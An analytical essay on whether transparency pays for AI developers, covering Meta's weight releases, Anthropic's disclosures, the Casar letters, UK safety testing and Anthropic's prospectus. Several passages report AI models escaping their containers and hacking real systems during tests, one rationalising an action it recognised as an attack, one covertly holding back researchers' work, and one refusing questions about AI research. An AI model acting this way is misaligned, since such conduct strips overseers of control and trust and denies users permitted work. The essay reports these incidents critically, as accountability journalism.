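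A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, given the risks of much more capable AI. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, saying it hoped to open later versions. By then Meta was also spending far more on AI and had more to lose by giving the results away. The risks it cited and its commercial interest both favored withholding the weights, just as OpenAI's stated reasons and commercial interest had both favored withholding the details of GPT-4.

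Meta still supports open weights as a policy. In July 2026 it signed an open letter in favour of them, along with OpenAI, Google and hundreds of other companies, according to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*. Signing the letter is weak evidence of a company's own practice, since neither OpenAI nor Google gives away its best models.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, nearly all from advertising. It grew both when Meta was the most open of the four companies and after Meta became more guarded, so revenue growth doesn't help judge either policy.

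### Anthropic

Anthropic has never released the weights of its main models. It publishes safety research, long system cards and regular risk reports, and its reputation rests partly on these publications. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the reports among the costly things it has done for safety. thezvi agrees that these things cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced it to act.

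The critic Nathan Calvin has faulted Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that incidents of Claude hacking real organisations were best explained by a badly set up test and were not evidence of "misaligned goals". The company later backed away from this claim. Calvin also criticised a draft law that would override significant parts of state law on AI. Anthropic publishes a lot about its models, but its representatives had been pitching this bill to lawmakers in private, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026).

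An older complaint is that Anthropic's promises were too vague to break. *Core views on AI safety* said the company might have to sound the alarm, or push for a pause, if the evidence suggested that AI would be very hard to make safe. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises the argument of a critic who could find no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop.

Publishing safety research did not win over all of Anthropic's customers. In July 2026 Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reported growing distrust among founders, software executives and researchers. Some had turned to cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with those of its customers and partners. One was a design tool that looked like a rival to Figma, whose chief executive said that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid". Others disliked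 a powerful model that refused to answer questions about AI research. A hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 covertly held back researchers' work until they noticed, and that the company then made the limits visible. People who had learned a lot about how likely Claude was to blackmail someone in a test still felt that Anthropic had withheld information they needed as customers.

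### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

For years, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's models before their release. On 1 September 2026 the company launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute, which had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

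The institute was not singled out, though the timing could lead someone who distrusts Anthropic to suppose that the company was avoiding a critic. The institute had recently published an account of an earlier model, Mythos 5, misbehaving in one of its tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In June the American government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, so the company had reason to be careful about a third.

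British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. Nobody confirmed this. The suspicion became more plausible on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American officials had tested them, and a senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the institute presumably got GPT-6 Astra because American officials had finished testing it.

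On this evidence, the episode reflects the actions of governments more than Anthropic's willingness to be tested. It also shows a weakness of confidential sharing, since a company may be willing to show its model to a foreign evaluator but unable to do so, and may not be free to explain why. Anthropic declined to comment on the refusal. The administration has also kept its own framework for AI security secret, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups from the left and the right had jointly asked for the framework's release.

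### The Casar letter

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the three incidents it had disclosed in July, in which its models gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic replied two weeks later. On 2 September Casar (2026) wrote back that the reply was insufficient and did not fully answer most of his questions. Nothing in the public record suggests that a government stopped Anthropic from answering them.

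Anthropic had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. According to Casar, it did not fully explain which models and dates the runs covered, or whether it could now rule out other incidents. It did not say how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its container, the sealed-off part of a computer meant to confine it. It also did not say which internal systems such a model could reach, and it did not release the logs.

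Anthropic had better reasons for some of these omissions than for others. A list of the systems that a rogue model could reach would help hackers, so the company should share it only in confidence. Full logs might contain raw chains of thought, which rivals could use. But the number of times that a model left its container and the dates of the test runs wouldn't help a competitor build a model, and the most likely harm from publishing them is embarrassment.

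Casar's best point concerns Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its commercial products "would have prevented" the behaviour. Outsiders could not test this claim without the logs, which Anthropic withheld, so the company was asking them to trust it. Anthropic partly addressed this two days before Casar's second letter, when it announced that METR would review the incidents.

A member of Congress can benefit from being hard on a famous company, and Anthropic's reply was not entirely evasive. The company disclosed that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the model's environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was not. It also disclosed that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

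OpenAI does fairly well in Casar's comparison. It published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, quarantined the model responsible and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic had begun searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This looks like the race to the top that Anthropic has long hoped for, with OpenAI taking the lead in this case.

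### What Anthropic told investors

Private companies don't have to disclose much about their finances, and outsiders had been learning about Anthropic's from other people. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 documents naming the company that were filed with the American securities regulator between January and mid-July 2026, none of them filed by Anthropic. Anthropic published its own prospectus on 26 October. A prospectus must list the risks to the business, and misleading investors about anything important is illegal, so it is a better guide to what the company believes than a blog post is.

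One of the risks concerns openness. In a passage that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face, and that they may do so again. This is the clearest statement by any of the four companies that disclosure can hurt a company. Most risks in a prospectus are things that might happen, but Anthropic says this one already has. It doesn't say how much the scrutiny hurt it, and a list of risks wouldn't normally cover the benefits of publishing, so the passage can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

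Another risk gives Anthropic a selfish reason to publish. The company warns that a serious accident with any developer's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. Anthropic therefore benefits when its rivals become safer.

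Suppose there are five AI companies, each with a 4% chance per year of an accident that would cost all five $1 billion each in lost sales. One of them, Tarn, finds a method that lowers the chance to 3%. If only Tarn uses it, Tarn saves an average of $10 million a year. If the other four use it too, Tarn saves another $40 million a year. Tarn should publish the method unless doing so would help its rivals take more than $40 million a year of its business. This argument works best for methods that prevent accidents without making a product more attractive, and badly for methods that do both.

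thezvi read the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. It does give the founders some protection from investors who would like the company to publish less. They collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells to the public.

Despite 93 pages of risks, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares on 19 November, and the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. Anthropic's publishing habits could not explain such fast swings.

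### Two contrasts

Ai2, the non-profit that releases its OLMo models with their data and code, is far more open than any of these companies, and it does not depend on sales. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia together awarded it $152 million to build open models for scientists. Openness helped Ai2 win that money because the funders wanted open models. But the sum is less than Anthropic now takes in on an average day, and nobody has shown that a developer can pay for a frontier model by giving everything away.

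Goodfire, a small company that studies what goes on inside neural networks, has the opposite difficulty because it sells safety research. In early 2025 it let anyone download some of its tools for looking inside Meta's Llama models, while it charged for Ember, a service built on the same kind of work. That April it raised $50 million from investors, including Anthropic. Free tools can attract customers and researchers, but if Goodfire published everything it knew, it would have little left to charge for. Premise 1, that what outsiders need overlaps little with what rivals could exploit, therefore fits a company that sells chatbots much better than one that sells safety research.

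### Whether openness paid

Anthropic is the obvious example of a partly open company that has done well. It took in $4.6 billion in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It then took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. The company reported an $80.7 billion loss for the first half, mostly because of an accounting rule that made some of its debts look larger as its value rose.

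It also had the highest transparency score of the four in 2025, but that doesn't show that openness helped it grow. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses and don't report what their models bring in, so only Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared. The more open of two companies would grow faster half the time even if openness made no difference. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't, as Axios explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

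By contrast, OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while its revenue more than tripled. This does not show that secrecy increased its revenue.

The better explanation for both companies is that they had good models and enough computing power to serve them when businesses had just started to buy AI in bulk. Anthropic's 2026 results support this. Its revenue grew by well over 100% in the second quarter but only about 45% in the third, though it published risk reports throughout. thezvi blames the slowdown mostly on the models, since people disliked several of Anthropic's releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to recover because Anthropic's next release was better.

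Success also makes openness easier to afford. Suppose 50 people, each costing $1 million a year, write and check Anthropic's system cards and risk reports. The total of $50 million would have been about 1% of the company's revenue in 2025 and about 0.14% of the $35 billion it took in during the year to September 2026. A struggling company might cut such a team first, so we would expect rich companies to publish more even if publishing won them no customers.

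The record does support the weaker claim that a company can publish hundreds of pages about its models' dangers, including embarrassing test results, and still grow extremely fast and raise a record sum from investors. Anthropic's example is enough to refute the view that this much candour ruins a company, but it doesn't show that candour helped. It also covers only the kind of openness that Anthropic chose. The company kept its model weights and training methods secret, and for years publishing its interpretability research gave away nothing of commercial value.

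New laws offer a weak test of the stronger claim, that publishing brings in more than it costs. California's SB 53 has required every large developer to publish safety documents since January 2026. This changed little for Anthropic and a lot for companies like xAI, so if the claim is true, companies like xAI should have gained ground. But there are very few such companies, much else happened to them in 2026, and customers have no reason to admire a company for doing what the law requires of every large developer.

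An experiment with customers would be more convincing. Tarn could take 2,000 businesses that are considering its model and send a random half of them an outside evaluator's report, including the bad news. It would offer both halves the same model at the same price, so any real difference in sales would come from the report. If 12% of the businesses that got the report signed a contract and 10% of the others did, the gap of 2 points would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, too large to tell whether the report had affected sales. With 8,000 businesses, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points, and a gap of 2 points would probably be real. Tarn would then have to weigh the extra sales against the cost of the report and whatever its rivals had learned from it.
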